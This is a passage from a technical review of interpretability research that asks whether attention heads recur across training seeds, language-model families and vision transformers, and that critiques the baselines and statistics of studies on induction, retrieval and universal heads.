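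The stability score doesn't subtract a baseline of this kind, so the dip shows that attention patterns in the middle layers vary more between runs, but not necessarily that fewer heads recur there. The gap between layers was slightly smaller in the 16-head models than in the 8-head models, but this comparison also lacks a baseline, and having twice as many candidates for each best match raises scores by chance.

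### Prompt length and the choice of texts

Stability also fell sharply when the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues tested 20 passages cut to six lengths, and attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens in longer texts. However, part of the fall comes from the causal mask, which leaves tokens in a short prompt few others to attend to, so that even different heads have similar attention patterns. The cosine similarity between a previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly falls from 0.68 at 5 tokens to 0.30 at 50, although neither head has changed.

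The main prompts are still short compared with these models' 1,024-token context window, so they may not trigger heads that act only on particular patterns. An induction head, for example, needs a repeated sequence, and a 40-token passage often won't contain one. When nothing triggers a head, the score compares only its default behaviour, usually how much attention it gives to the first token.

The score uses only attention patterns, so even a value of 1.0 would show that two heads are the same only in the weakest of the three senses.

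### Does AdamW make heads more alike?

Bali and colleagues looked for properties of a layer that go with low stability and found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the two-layer models, the correlation is always 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. The other 18 configurations are more informative:

| Layers | Configurations | Correlation between query-weight size and stability |
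|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | −0.22 to −0.96 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.03 to −0.84 |
| 12 | 2 | −0.51 and −0.82 |

All 18 are negative, but each is based on only 4 to 12 layers, and only four would be significant on their own at the usual 5% level. Query weights are also an awkward measure, because a head's key weights can offset them. The size of the query–key product would be a better one.

This correlation motivated a test of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. AdamW increased stability in all the models without MLPs and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs. The gain was small in the shallower models with MLPs. Prediction quality on a separate collection of Wikipedia text hardly changed.

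By shrinking the weights, weight decay can make attention patterns more similar without making the heads prefer the same tokens, so higher similarity doesn't guarantee that a lab's interpretability results will carry over to the next training run. Suppose two heads can each attend to ten tokens. One gives the third token an attention score of 4, the other gives the seventh token a 4, and both give all their other tokens a 0. After the softmax, the cosine similarity of their attention weights is 0.04. If weight decay halves the scores, the similarity rises to 0.36, and if it halves them again, to 0.82. The heads still prefer different tokens, but their patterns look alike because each head now spreads its attention more evenly.

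The same effect could account for some of the correlation with query weights, since larger weights produce sharper attention, which makes any disagreement between heads more visible. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW made head outputs smaller. This shows that weight decay was working, but not that it made the heads' functions more alike. Measuring the similarity of random pairs of heads would help test this. If it rose as much under AdamW as the similarity of the best matches did, flatter attention would explain the gain.

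The comparison for GPT-2 small has another weakness, because its AdamW runs used a learning rate of 0.0001 and its Adam runs used 0.00005. The shallower models used 0.0001 throughout, so they provide cleaner evidence. GPT-2 small is also wider than those models and was trained on 9 billion tokens of a different text collection, compared with 2 billion for the others, so its scores are weak evidence that depth alone increases instability.

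### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

Models from different runs may behave alike, even though their heads differ a lot, because the different heads add up to nearly the same total. Bali and colleagues tested this by comparing the residual streams of different runs just after each attention layer had added its output. In all configurations, the residual streams were more similar across runs than the heads were.

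The head score and the residual-stream score can't be compared fairly because they are on different scales. The head score is a cosine similarity between attention patterns, while the residual-stream score is CKA. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 therefore don't show that the residual stream is more stable than the heads.

CKA also has reasons to be high here. Both models read the same tokens, and the stream still carries an encoding of each token when it reaches the first attention layer. Two untrained models would therefore already agree to some extent about which positions are similar, simply because the same words recur. In addition, CKA tends to be too high when there are few data points relative to the number of coordinates. For two sets of pure noise, the linear version of CKA is about

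$$\frac{d}{d+n},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ the number of data points. With 512 coordinates and one data point for each of 100 prompts, that is 0.84. With 5,000 data points, it would be 0.09. Real activations vary mostly in a small number of directions, so the effect on them is smaller, but the version of CKA that Bali and colleagues used has the same bias.

The criterion for agreement also differs. CKA ignores rotations, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal for models trained from different seeds. It compared seeds of a two-layer transformer and of Pythia-70M and concluded that they learn the same features, in the sense that the feature directions line up after a rotation but not before it. If so, CKA should be high, but a direction found in one model's residual stream would be useless in the other until someone had worked out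 the rotation.

It remains plausible that different heads produce the same total. A fairer test would use CKA to measure similarity across seeds for both the summed output of a layer's heads and the outputs of individual matched heads, on the same tokens. Each measurement would also need its own baseline, since a sum of twelve heads and a single head will not have the same score by chance.

### Are the unstable heads the important ones?

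Bali and colleagues also set the output of each head in an anchor run to zero, one head at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to be negative in later layers, meaning that less stable heads there mattered more. They conclude that the most critical heads may be the hardest to find again in another run. They are more careful in their summary for general readers, where they write only that unstable heads are relatively more important "in some deeper layers".

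The evidence better supports the cautious version of the claim. With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant, and these were small. Resting heads, which nearly always attend to the first token, might also produce the pattern without any deeper connection between stability and importance. They are easy to match because many heads in other runs do the same, and removing one does little harm. Heads that do something specific would then be less stable and more important by comparison. Repeating the analysis without the first token or without the resting heads could rule this out.

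### Heads with a known job

The stability score covers all heads but doesn't identify what any of them does. Other studies start from a particular function and look for heads that perform it in every run. Their results can support three separate claims: that the runs share a type of head, that heads of this type are at the same depth, and that each run has the same number of them. If one run has a previous-token head in layer 3 and another has two in layer 4, the runs share the type but differ in both depth and number.

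There is strong evidence that language models trained from different seeds learn previous-token heads. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. At each point, he measured every head's average attention to the previous token across ten English stories of about 1,000 words, and recorded the highest value in each model. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation.

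Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. Some of this difference may be due to the measure, which takes the highest value among all the heads in a model. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, 16 times as many as Pythia-14M, so its best head would probably score higher even if the typical head were no better.

Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a harder case in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looking for heads that help a model work out which sense of an ambiguous word is intended. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the word "marinated" shows that "lamb" is food, so they measured how much attention each head directs from "lamb" to "marinated". In the main release of Pythia-14M, the strongest head put 0.76 of its attention there on average. They also found a strong head in each of nine other seeds, and attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

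In these sentences, the helpful word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that attends to it could be a word-sense head or just a previous-token head. To tell which, Rivière and Trott tested the main release with a phrase inserted between the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The strongest head mostly attended to "of", the word now just before "lamb", but a second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". When the helpful word was a verb instead, almost entirely different heads attended to it.

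The comparison across seeds used only the original sentences, so it shows only that every seed has a head that attends from the noun to the word before it, as expected if each seed has a previous-token head. It is still unknown whether each seed also has a counterpart of the second, more flexible head.

### Same type, different layer

The layer containing these heads varied much more than the timing. The head with the most attention to the helpful word was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott found previous-token heads in the same two layers. Across the four model sizes, the layer varied even more, although previous-token attention was somewhat stronger in the middle of the network and weaker in later layers. The results on position also changed when he used a different measure of previous-token attention, but the results on timing did not.

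A split like this lowers scores that compare heads only within the same layer. If five of the nine seeds have the head in layer 3 and four have it in layer 4, a same-layer search would miss the true counterpart in 20 of the 36 pairs of seeds, even though every seed has the head. Such splits could cause some of the middle-layer instability that Bali and colleagues measured, which would be consistent with their map of matches in neighbouring layers. Splits can't be the whole explanation, because the dip in stability persisted when heads could match across layers.

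### Same type, different number

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues counted heads of each type in four runs of a small language model (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024). The model has two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. Besides previous-token and induction heads, they looked for current-token heads, which attend mainly to the token at their own position. The table lists the heads' positions in each run, numbered from 0 to 7 within each layer.

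| Run | Previous-token (first layer) | Current-token (first layer) | Induction (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |

Every run has all three types of head. As expected, their position within the layer is arbitrary. The number of heads also varies. Two runs have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two have one of each. The extra heads of both types appear in the same runs, which would make sense if each induction head used its own previous-token head. But with only four runs, the probability of such a coincidence is one in six.

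The agreement about depth means little in this model because it has only two layers. An induction head that relies on a previous-token head must be in a later layer, so the previous-token head has to be in the first layer and the induction head in the second.

Bali and colleagues' stability score can't show whether two runs have different numbers of the same kind of head, because it allows several heads to share a best match. If run 1 has two induction heads and run 2 has only one, both could be matched to that one.

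The types in the table clearly recur, but they account for only three to five of the 16 heads in each run. Wang and colleagues call the other 11 to 13 multigram heads, which appear to help predict common sequences of tokens. This category includes every head that doesn't fit another type, so its presence in every run is not surprising. In run 1, they found that some multigram heads specialise in matching brackets, and that one of the two induction heads is more important for punctuation and special characters. They didn't classify the heads of the other runs in this much detail.

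They did find some indirect evidence about the rest. For each head, they tracked a measure of how sensitive the model's error is to changes in the head's weights, then sorted the curves from run 1 into groups. The same grouping worked fairly well for heads in the other three runs, although it misclassified a previous-token head in run 2 as a current-token head.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used the same four runs to estimate how changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of individual tokens. They then drew a map for each run that places tokens close together if they depend on the heads in similar ways. The four maps look very similar at a large scale. For example, all have a region for long sequences of spaces, though it developed differently in two of the runs. But each map combines all 16 heads, so two runs could have similar maps even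 if their heads don't match one to one.

### When the seed decides the algorithm

Models from different runs can differ in how they solve a task, as well as in where a head is or how many copies of it they have. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to sort 16 different numbers. They kept the order of the training data fixed and varied only the starting weights. All the models they analysed learned to sort almost perfectly, but they differed in which of two methods they used.

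Removing the second attention layer exposed the difference. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the rest failed almost completely. In the standard setting, 26 of the 100 models needed both layers. These models could handle longer lists and shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, the latter being extremely rare in training, while the models that used only the first layer failed on both.

In the one-layer solution, the first head attends mainly to the next larger number but also to several others nearby, and later parts of the network select the right one. In the two-layer solution, the first head usually handles numbers that are close together and the second handles larger gaps. The first head can also set an upper limit for the second, leaving it fewer numbers to choose from.

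The first layer would mislead someone matching heads between the two models. In both solutions, its head attends mostly to the next larger number, so the attention patterns could look fairly similar on ordinary lists even though the algorithms differ. Only one of the models needs the second head.

The seed had this influence only under certain settings. Both layers normally start with weights of the same typical size, 0.01. When Gatmiry and colleagues increased this to 0.013 in the second layer, all 100 runs needed both layers. When they increased it to 0.012 in the first layer instead, none did. In a version of the task with more possible numbers, every run needed both layers when the model's width was 32, and none did when it was 80. Two teams with slightly different settings could therefore find different heads, even if each team found the same heads in all of its own runs.

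It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The researchers deliberately gave the models a layer they didn't need, since one layer is enough to sort a list of distinct numbers. The results also changed when the models had more heads. With two heads per layer, some runs still used only the first layer, but those models no longer failed on long lists. With up to three heads per layer, a model needed every head in the layers it used, but with four or eight, those layers more often had heads it didn't need. Language models have many more heads, but they also have far more to learn, and Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the seed determines which algorithm a larger model learns from natural data.

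## Do different families of language models share heads?

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models come from different companies, which chose their own training texts and, in most cases, their own tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). If "unbelievable" is one token in one model and three in another, the two models' attention tables have different sizes, so researchers can't compare them entry by entry, the way Bali and colleagues compared models trained from different seeds. Most researchers therefore pick a job that a head might do, devise a test for it, score every head in every model, and check whether each model has some heads that score high.

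### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known result of this approach. As in the Marlow Finch example, they rely on a previous-token head to find the token that followed the current one last time, and they raise the probability that it comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, which rules out heads that merely attend to plausible next words. The test sequence is 25 random tokens repeated four times, and an induction head must do well on two scores. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head's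 output favours the token it attends to over the others in the sequence.

The Anthropic researchers examined 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in all the standard models with at least two layers and in none with only one, as expected, since the mechanism needs two heads in successive layers. They appeared abruptly and early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in the larger models. But the team trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so the study is mainly evidence about the effect of model size. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported finding heads that met the definition of an induction head in models from other developers, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

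In Anthropic's models with 24 and 40 layers, most of these heads formed in the first half of the network, whereas Lieberum found them mostly from the middle onwards.

The circuit behind induction heads can vary too. The Anthropic team saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. Given "cup lamp fish cup", with one token per word, an earlier head attends from the second "cup" back to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head shifts this to 2, attends to "lamp" at that position and copies it. Both versions pass the test, but only the original needs a previous-token head.

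Even within one model, heads that pass the test can do different things on real text. These three come from Anthropic's 40-layer model:

| What the head does on real text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Attends to the next word to translate | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Finds earlier lines of the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

If another family's model also had a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, the score wouldn't show which of these three it resembled.

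### Retrieval heads

An induction head needs a repeated token to set it off. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch an answer from anywhere in a long text. They hid a short sentence (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle could answer. A head gets credit for a needle token if, at the moment the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ gets credit for, then

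$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

If a needle has ten tokens and a head attends to the right place for nine of them, the head scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. The score depends on where the head attends and what the model outputs. Unlike the induction test, it doesn't measure what the head itself copies.

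All eleven models tested had such heads, which made up only about 3% to 6% of the total. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. The models came from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, but many were further-trained versions of others on the list, so at most six come from separate pretraining runs.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the search in five languages with newer models. They set the threshold at 0.01, a tenth of Wu and colleagues' threshold, and counted heads that passed it in at least one language.

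| | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads / all heads | 203 / 784 | 212 / 1,024 | 183 / 1,024 |
| Active in all five languages | 57.6% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Active in one language only | 13.3% | 25.9% | 12.0% |

By this count, retrieval heads make up 18% to 26% of all heads, so the small and steady share in the earlier study depends partly on the cutoff used to define a retrieval head. The families also differ in the share of retrieval heads that were active only in English, which was a fifth in Phi-3.5, compared with 4.9% and 7.1% in the other two models.

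Patel and colleagues then put the needle in one language and asked for the answer in another. The heads that attended to the right source word in this test, which they call retrieval-transition heads, were mostly different from the ordinary retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the 15 strongest retrieval-transition heads for English were also among the 15 strongest ordinary retrieval heads. The retrieval-transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, whereas many of the ordinary retrieval heads were near the end. They report the same pattern in other model families, so "retrieval head" covers at least two recurring types that an English-only test would not separate.

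### Why high scorers are weaker evidence than matched heads

Some of this recurrence was inevitable. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so any model that can recite a hidden sentence must have heads that bring it forward. The more informative finding is that the models concentrate this retrieval in particular heads. They could have spread it thinly over hundreds of heads, or relayed the sentence through intermediate positions, and then few heads would have scored well.

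Finding a high-scoring head in each model also does not establish how many such heads each model has or which ones correspond. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B that attended to at least part of the needle in every test, and 36 in a long-context version of Yi-6B. If each head could have only one partner, at least 24 of the Yi heads would be left without a partner of the same kind. Evidence that two particular heads match would have to show that the Llama head resembles its Yi partner more than it resembles Yi's other retrieval heads, on texts that were not used to choose the pair.

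The same limit applies when the test uses weights. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, studied each head's value–output map $U = W_O W_V$, which turns what the head reads into what it writes. In some heads, applying the map twice gives nearly the same result as applying it once, apart from a scale factor:

$$U^2 \approx \alpha U.$$

A map that triples one direction and erases all others satisfies $U^2 = \alpha U$ exactly, with $\alpha = 3$. Feng and Li score each head by the squared cosine similarity between $U^2$ and $U$. This score doesn't change under the within-head symmetries or a rotation of the residual stream, so it can be compared between models without aligning them.

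In six Pythia, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters, 4% to 8% of heads scored at least 0.9. When Feng and Li paired each head's output matrix with the value matrix of another head in the same layer, no pair scored near 0.9, and the typical score was about 0.0001. The property therefore comes from training the two matrices together. In the three largest models, about 70% of the heads scoring at least 0.9 had a negative $\alpha$, so a second application reverses the direction of the first.

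This is good evidence that a kind of head recurs across models, including very large ones. But Feng and Li didn't pair heads across models, and their score doesn't measure where a head attends or which direction it preserves, so two heads could both score 0.95 while copying unrelated features.

### Universal heads in Llama and Qwen

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched by damage instead. Removing heads one at a time is slow, because Llama-3.1-8B alone has 1,024. They removed many at once, in random combinations, and recorded the accuracy $y$ on a task each time. They then fitted

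$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon.$$

Each row of $\Phi$ marks the heads removed in one test, $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is what the sum of these effects doesn't explain. The fitting method favours solutions in which most of the $x_j$ are zero. If only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up, 100 or 200 tests are enough to find them.

Most of the important heads mattered for only one capability. In all six models, removing the top five heads for mathematics cut accuracy on school maths problems by 23 to 61 points but lowered scores on general benchmarks by little more than one point. A few heads mattered for several capabilities. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and found them in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models. In the table, L1H29 means head 29 in layer 1, with both counted from zero. The numbers are changes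 in accuracy, in points, after removing that head alone.

| Model (heads per layer) | Head | Maths | Code | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −13.2 |
| | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | −37.9 |
| | L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (24) | L0H22 | −27.3 | −18.0 | −12.8 |
| | L0H23 | −4.1 | −19.2 | −14.2 |
| | L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (32) | L0H29 | −10.2 | −24.2 | −9.3 |
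| | L0H31 | −16.4 | −22.5 | −4.1 |
| | L1H29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −23.4 |
| | L1H31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −23.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (28) | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (40) | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | −1.9 |

Besides giving wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B without L1H29 often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning on maths problems. On one set of coding problems, it kept returning a function that tests for prime numbers, whatever the question.

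Bair and colleagues say the universal heads are typically among the last heads of the first or second layer. That fits Llama but not Qwen, where they are the fourth of 28 heads and the 28th of 40. Removing one of Llama's second-layer heads lowers scores on general benchmarks by 23 to 38 points, while removing either Qwen head lowers them by at most 5.

The agreement within Llama seems suspiciously close. Head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models, yet the universal heads in the second layer are numbers 29 and 31 in both the 8B and 1B models. If the order were random, the chance of getting the same two numbers out of 32 would be one in 496.

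The universal heads of the 1B and 8B Llama models match because Meta pruned the 1B model, like the 3B one, from Llama-3.1-8B. The 3B model's heads are consistent with this explanation, although they are numbered differently. All three models divide the heads of each layer into eight groups that share keys and values, and every universal head in the table's Llama rows belongs to the last group. The three Llama models therefore count as one case, which leaves two independent families with universal heads.

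In both Llama and Qwen, removing certain very early heads does broad damage. Every later layer builds on the output of the early ones, so we would expect the most disruptive heads to be there even if they did different jobs in each family. Bair and colleagues examined attention patterns only in Llama-3.1-8B, where L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the token that marks the start of the text. Without the same check in Qwen, the ablations don't show that the two families share a head.

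Related models don't always have heads with the same roles either. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads mattered for a range of multiple-choice knowledge tests, and removing a single one could reduce accuracy to chance. Bair and colleagues found no such head in the 8B model.

### Comparing heads at the same position

Heads at the same position show almost no similarity across model families. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, which the source text did not support, they scored each head based on how much it attended to the source. Across the 1,024 positions, the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.04. Head 13 of layer 30 scored close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. They report the same mismatch for other hallucinated tokens.

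Wu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in retrieval scores, which correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its further-trained versions but below 0.1 between families. They attribute the low correlation to different pretraining recipes, but the arbitrary order of heads could be enough to explain it.

Suppose a layer has four heads in each model, with these values:

| Head number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
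|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The correlation is exactly zero, although model B has the same four values in a different order.

A high correlation after reordering would prove just as little here. With only one number per head, sorting both models' heads by that number gives a correlation near 1 even if the heads have nothing in common, so a useful test needs many numbers per head.

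For this feature, even the layers of the two models don't line up well by number. Reordering heads within a layer doesn't change the layer's average, so if both models had clearly larger values at the same depths, the correlation would have been higher than 0.04 even with the heads scrambled.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried to undo the scrambling by relabelling the layers and heads of each model to fit a common scheme. An ordinary classifier trained on the relabelled models did worse than a network designed to ignore the order of the heads. The relabelling may have matched the wrong heads, or there may have been no exact matches to find. Their comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

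### Agreement above the level of single heads

Agreement between families is much stronger when researchers add up the heads. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, average the attention patterns of all heads in layer $i$ into one table $A^{(i)}$. Information can also stay where it is, which they represent by the identity matrix $I$. For a model with two layers, the possible routes are

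$$(A^{(2)} + I)(A^{(1)} + I) = I + \big(A^{(1)} + A^{(2)}\big) + A^{(2)}A^{(1)}.$$

The middle term covers information that moves between positions once, and the last term covers information that moves twice. Dividing each term by its number of routes gives first-order and second-order attention. Models of any depth have both, so they can be compared without aligning their layers.

Liang and colleagues compared two models by taking one model's first-order table for a text and ranking the other model's tables for many texts by visual similarity to it. Among Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the table for the same text came first in 83% to 96% of cases. Among BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three older models that process text in both directions, the range was 52% to 92%. The similarity disappeared when the researchers perturbed the models' weights, so it depends on what the models learned.

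Attention in Llama and Qwen is similar enough that a network trained on Llama's attention can also use Qwen's. Liang and colleagues trained a small network to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, using only the first- and second-order attention of Llama-3.2-3B. When given the attention of Qwen2-1.5B instead, with no further training, the network was right 30.5% of the time. A network trained on Qwen's own attention was right 34.9% of the time, and prompting Qwen directly for the relation gave the right answer 7.7% of the time.

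Two models can have the same average attention pattern across heads without sharing any heads. For example, if model A has one head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the first token, and both heads in model B divide their attention equally between those two tokens, the averages are identical even though no head in A has a counterpart in B.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, separate the two levels directly. For head $h$ and token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, they average the attention that the token receives and weight it by the size of the vector that the head copies from there:

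$$m_j^{(h)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_{ij}^{(h)}\,\lVert W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}\rVert.$$

Summing over heads shows how much attention each token gets from the whole model. Summing over tokens shows how much of the total each head accounts for. The two can behave quite differently, as in this made-up case:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model A, head 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
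| Model B, head 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Model B, head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In both models token 1 receives 0.6 and token 2 receives 0.4, but the heads contribute in different proportions.

Real models show a similar pattern. Maiorca and colleagues compared 67 models from 38 families, spreading each token's value over its characters because the models use different tokenizers. On average, a model's per-token profile had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. A model's per-head profile was nearly the same on both halves of the documents (a correlation of 0.99), but the correlation between models of different architectures was only 0.37.

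The 0.37 describes how models distribute attention over their depth, because Maiorca and colleagues grouped heads into ten bands by relative depth before comparing models. They did this because heads in different models have no known correspondence. Two models with identical heads in different layers would also get a low figure, so the 0.37 alone doesn't show that the models have different heads. Maiorca and colleagues cite earlier work for the separate claim that individual heads generally can't be identified across models.

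Maiorca and colleagues also offer an explanation for the shared per-token profile that doesn't involve heads. They prove that if two sufficiently smooth models make nearly the same next-token predictions, those predictions must also be similarly sensitive to a small change in each input token. The attention a token receives tracks this sensitivity fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They also measured sensitivity in Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention heads. It agreed with the per-token attention of the 67 models about as well as a transformer's sensitivity did.

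## Do vision and vision-language models share heads?

Vision transformers trained in very different ways share some kinds of heads, but there is much less evidence that particular heads correspond than there is for language models. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, sometimes share nearly the same list of heads. Most of that overlap probably comes from inherited weights, because developers usually build such a model by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model.

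### What a head can do with an image

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The models studied in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, or 196 patches. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

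If we number the patches from left to right and top to bottom, the patch to the left of patch $i$ is $i-1$ and the patch above it is $i-14$, so a head that reads the left neighbour is similar to a previous-token head. Without a causal mask, a head can just as easily read to the right or downwards. It could also spread its attention along a row or column, or over all the patches of one object. We could see any of these in the attention pattern, but not whether the head copies the object's colour or its shape.

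Attention patterns are easier to compare in vision than in language. Two vision models that use the same grid have attention tables of the same size, whereas two language models may split the same text into different tokens. Unrelated heads also overlap less in vision models because there is no causal mask. On a 14 × 14 grid, if one head spreads its attention evenly over its own row and another over its own column, they share one patch at every position, and their cosine similarity is $1/14 \approx 0.07$. Still, most research on vision heads has described what each model's heads do without pairing them across models.

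### Head roles under different kinds of training

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) examined five large vision transformers, each with 24 layers of 16 heads. OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP (its open version) and BLIP learned from images with captions. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and a supervised ViT learned to classify labelled images.

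Models like CLIP place images and captions in a shared space, so researchers can describe a head in words. They take a long list of captions and pick the few that best explain the variation in the head's output. In OpenCLIP, this method links head 7 of layer 22 to seasons, head 11 of the same layer to shades of grey, and head 10 of layer 23 to numbers. Other heads are matched with captions about animals, letters or places.

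Such labels depend on which token's output one reads. Head 8 of layer 22 looks like a letter head at the class token. At the ordinary patches, the main direction of variation in its output matches captions about landscapes and irregular shapes, and letters appear only in the second.

Basile and colleagues then checked whether a head keeps its role when the images change. They compared each head's main directions of variation on ImageNet with those on 13 other sets of images, including one of random noise. Early heads had almost the same directions on every set, while in the last layers only a few heads stood out for each set. The number head, for example, was highly active on both handwritten digits and house numbers. But all these tests compare a head with itself on different images.

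The five models share more general patterns. A single direction accounts for about half of the variation in a typical head's output in the early layers and about a tenth in the late layers. The useful information is also concentrated in a few heads. Basile and colleagues removed everything except 5% of a model's heads, about 19 out of 384, and measured its average accuracy on ten classification tasks. The table compares heads chosen using labelled images to heads chosen at random.

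| Model | Whole model | Best 5% of heads | Random 5% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 70% | 73% | 33% |
| CLIP | 69% | 69% | 31% |
| BLIP | 59% | 61% | 28% |
| DINOv2 | 63% | 61% | 23% |
| Supervised ViT | 58% | 56% | 32% |

In all five models, a small subset of heads does about as well as the whole network. However, the best heads were chosen separately for each model, so the result doesn't show whether DINOv2's 19 heads correspond to CLIP's.

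The models agree on which sets of images resemble ImageNet, with an average correlation of 0.97, but this is not evidence that they share heads. Basile and colleagues averaged over all heads before computing the correlation, so the models could agree this closely even if they divided the work among their heads in unrelated ways.

For the three models that learned from captions, the captions could suggest which heads to compare. If two models each had a head described by seasons, a researcher could test whether the two heads' outputs agree on new images. The shared label alone would be weak evidence, because the method always returns the nearest captions on its list, however poorly they fit. The closest thing to direct evidence of matching heads in vision transformers so far comes from model merging, where Li and Shen found a head order that left only a small loss barrier between two ViT-Base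 models.

### Rows and columns

The way models encode position allows a more specific test. Some vision transformers add a position vector to each patch at the input. Others use rotary encoding, which rotates half of the coordinate pairs in each query and key according to the patch's row and the other half according to its column. Rotary models have no other source of position information, so their heads have to add it to the residual stream.

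Mannes and colleagues looked for the heads that do this in four rotary models. Naver ViT-B and the smaller naver ViT-S share a training recipe, reg1-gap was trained with a different one, and DINOv3 was trained without labels.

Mannes and colleagues switched off the row rotations in the first six layers, which removed the row information. They left the rotations on in the last six layers, which partly rebuilt that information. They then also switched off one head's row rotations in the later layers and measured how much worse a simple classifier became at predicting each patch's row from the residual stream. They did the same for columns. The table lists the heads that clearly favoured rows or columns, out of the three or four in each model that contributed most to rebuilding position.

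| Model | Mainly rows | Mainly columns |
|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 1, 2, 6 | – |
| naver ViT-S | 0, 4 | – |
| reg1-gap | 7, 9 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | – | 2, 9 |

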